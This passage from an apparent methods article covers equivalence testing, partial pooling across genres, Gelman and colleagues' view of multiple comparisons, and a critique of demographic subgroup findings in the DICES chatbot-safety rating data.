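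The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points. They then run two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one to see if they can reject an advantage of 5 points or more for version B, and the other a disadvantage of 5 points or more. If they can reject both, they can call the versions equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

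In the invented study, that interval extends 7 points either side of the observed gap. Even if both versions had the same observed average, the interval would run from −7 to 7 and the equivalence test would fail, so no result from 24 people could show that the versions are within 5 points of each other. If the versions are truly equal, a study needs about 140 people to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points.

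It takes even more people to show that a subgroup makes no difference. The 90% interval for the difference in version B's advantage between experienced and inexperienced users extends about 14 points either side of the estimate. Twenty-four people are therefore far too few to support a statement such as "the benefit did not depend on experience".

A result can also be both significant and equivalent. With 5,000 people, a 1-point gap would differ significantly from zero and still fall well inside the margin. Small studies usually show neither a difference nor equivalence, and researchers should then report the result as inconclusive. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data so that they can't choose one just wide enough to show equivalence.

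### Pooling three genres

Intervals show the uncertainty but, unlike partial pooling, don't change the estimates, so the largest of several estimates is still probably too large.

Suppose a different study has separate groups of people write short stories, cover letters and news reports, and raters score the texts from 1 to 7. Version B's advantage is 1.2 points for stories, 0.3 for cover letters and 0.0 for news reports, each with a standard error of 0.5. The average advantage is 0.5.

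The three estimates have a variance of 0.39. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.5² = 0.25, so a simple estimate of how much the true effects vary between genres is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14. If τ² is this between-genre variance and s is the standard error, each pooled estimate is

average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (genre's own estimate − average)

The fraction is 0.14/0.39, or 0.36, so each genre's estimate keeps 36% of its distance from the average. For short stories, this gives 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.75. The estimate for cover letters rises to 0.43 and the estimate for news reports rises to 0.32.

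Pooling moves the genre estimates closer together because a high estimate is probably partly due to luck, and the other genres help to show how much. It would move them even closer if the standard errors were larger, and would hardly move them if the genres truly differed a lot.

A standard test for heterogeneity gives only weak evidence that the effects differ between genres. Adding up the squared distances from the average and dividing by s² gives 0.78/0.25 = 3.1. With three genres, chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 21% of the time (p ≈ 0.21). But three genres are too few to show that the effects are the same.

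They are also too few to determine τ². A 95% interval for the standard deviation between genres runs from 0 to almost 4 points, on a scale that spans only 6. Even if the true value of τ² were exactly 0.14, the simple estimate would be zero or below in nearly half of such studies, and the method would then give every genre the same effect. The table shows how much the results depend on τ².

| Standard deviation between genres | Short stories | Cover letters | News reports |
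|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.37 (the estimate above) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| No pooling | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, write that with few groups, conventional estimates of the variation between groups are often degenerate. The usual remedy is a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends the half-t family of priors when there are few groups. Gelman (2011) describes a simpler method in which a weak prior keeps the estimated variance above zero.

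A prior prevents absurd estimates, but it can't replace missing data about genres. With only three genres, the prior largely determines how far pooling moves the estimates. It is therefore sensible to report the pooled results under several assumptions, as in the table, next to the unpooled estimates.

### Can pooling replace corrections?

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that the real risks in comparing two groups are getting the sign of the difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. They don't worry about false positives because, in social science, the true difference is almost never exactly zero. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, whereas a multilevel model estimates all the groups together and pulls their estimates towards each other.

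Pooling makes comparisons between groups more cautious. Compared with the unpooled analysis, it multiplies the number of standard errors separating two groups by

1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

In the example, short stories and news reports are 1.7 standard errors apart before pooling and 1.0 afterwards. Pooling adjusts the estimates more when the groups seem to differ less.

Gelman and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. The study's estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18, and pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 simulated studies, first with true effects that varied little between schools and then with effects that varied more.

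| True standard deviation between schools | Analysis | Pairs that differed significantly | Share of those with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller variation, the separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and the multilevel model did so in 5%. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Gelman and colleagues drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, and left the separate estimates uncorrected. A correction would also have reduced the 47%, but it would not have improved the estimates.

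Pooling can also make it easier to establish that a treatment works within each group. In data from a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites, separate 95% intervals excluded zero at seven sites, and Bonferroni intervals did so at five. When Gelman and colleagues also split the babies by birth weight, the Bonferroni intervals were typically at least twice as wide as those from the pooled model. Four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the pooled model's came close to including it. This gain in precision comes from using data from the other sites, so it depends on the assumption that results at one site are informative about the others.

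Statisticians call that assumption exchangeability. Before seeing the data, researchers should have no reason to expect a larger effect in one group than in another. If they do have a reason, they should build it into the model. Effects in three genres might be exchangeable, but effects on clarity scores, time spent and feelings of ownership are not, because those outcomes measure different things. Gelman and colleagues also warn against treating a complicated design, such as five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, as 120 interchangeable effects. They say that modelling such structures needs more research.

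They accept conventional corrections where true effects are practically zero. One of their examples is a claim, with a p-value of 0.015, that very attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons the data allowed, and the result would not survive a Bonferroni correction for 20. They also think false discovery rate methods can make sense in genetics, where researchers expect a few real effects among thousands of zeros.

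Pooling also can't account for results left out of the model. If researchers studied ten genres but included only the three with the largest effects, the estimates would move towards an average that is too high. For a small evaluation with a handful of genres, pooling therefore complements full reporting but can't replace it. A correction for a few planned comparisons is also easier to defend than a between-genre variance estimated from three numbers.

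### Rater groups in chatbot safety data

Multilevel models have more data to draw on when many people rate the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label, 104 remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

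The study by Aroyo and colleagues is unusually large, since most rating studies have three to five raters per item, but its subgroups are still small. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, or about 10 in each.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 rater-conversation pairs. Their ordinal model had three possible answers (safe, unsure and unsafe) and allowed for differences between raters and between conversations. It also included each rater's ethnicity, gender, age group and education, and the interactions of ethnicity with the other three.

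For each effect, they report the probability that it has the estimated sign and the probability that it exceeds 0.05 in that direction, because they treat smaller effects as negligible. The second probability works somewhat like an equivalence test, because it measures how likely the effect is to be large enough to matter, not just to exist. For gender, the two probabilities were 89% and 83%, and the probability of a large effect was 38%.

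Homan and colleagues found no clear differences between most ethnic groups when they held everything else constant, but they found interactions. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. Indigenous raters reacted more strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the difference for White raters was 11 points.

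Ratings also varied with age, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section links older age groups to fewer "safe" ratings, whereas the discussion reports that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe".

The findings about Indigenous raters are based on ten people. The paper calls it "striking" that those with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times the odds of White raters of finding content unsafe. The 95% interval for this odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference. The effect has a 94% probability of being positive, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.12 under a nearly flat prior. The evidence on severity is stronger, with a probability of 99%, but the model has roughly 50 interactions, and about one would reach 99% by chance if none were real.

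The model partially pools the individual raters and the individual conversations, but not the demographic effects. Each demographic effect has its own coefficient with a wide prior, which hardly pulls the estimates together. The argument of Gelman and colleagues therefore doesn't cover the interactions that Homan and colleagues highlight. The researchers could have pooled these interactions by treating each combination of ethnicity and gender as a draw from a common distribution. Estimates for the smallest groups would then have moved most.

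The models also contain no term for country, although some raters were in India and others in the United States, so differences between South Asian and White raters may partly reflect where they live. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that adding the interactions barely improved the models' predictions. Their data are a good reason to recruit varied raters, but the results for particular small groups are hypotheses to test on new raters.

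*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) later extended the approach to AI-generated images, with a dataset of 1,000 prompts and many ratings of each. It reports significant differences between demographic groups in what people find harmful, and these vary with context. Pandita and colleagues ran simulations using the 350 DICES conversations and recommend collecting ratings from more people per item. Comparisons between groups of raters require that these extra people include more members of the smallest groups.
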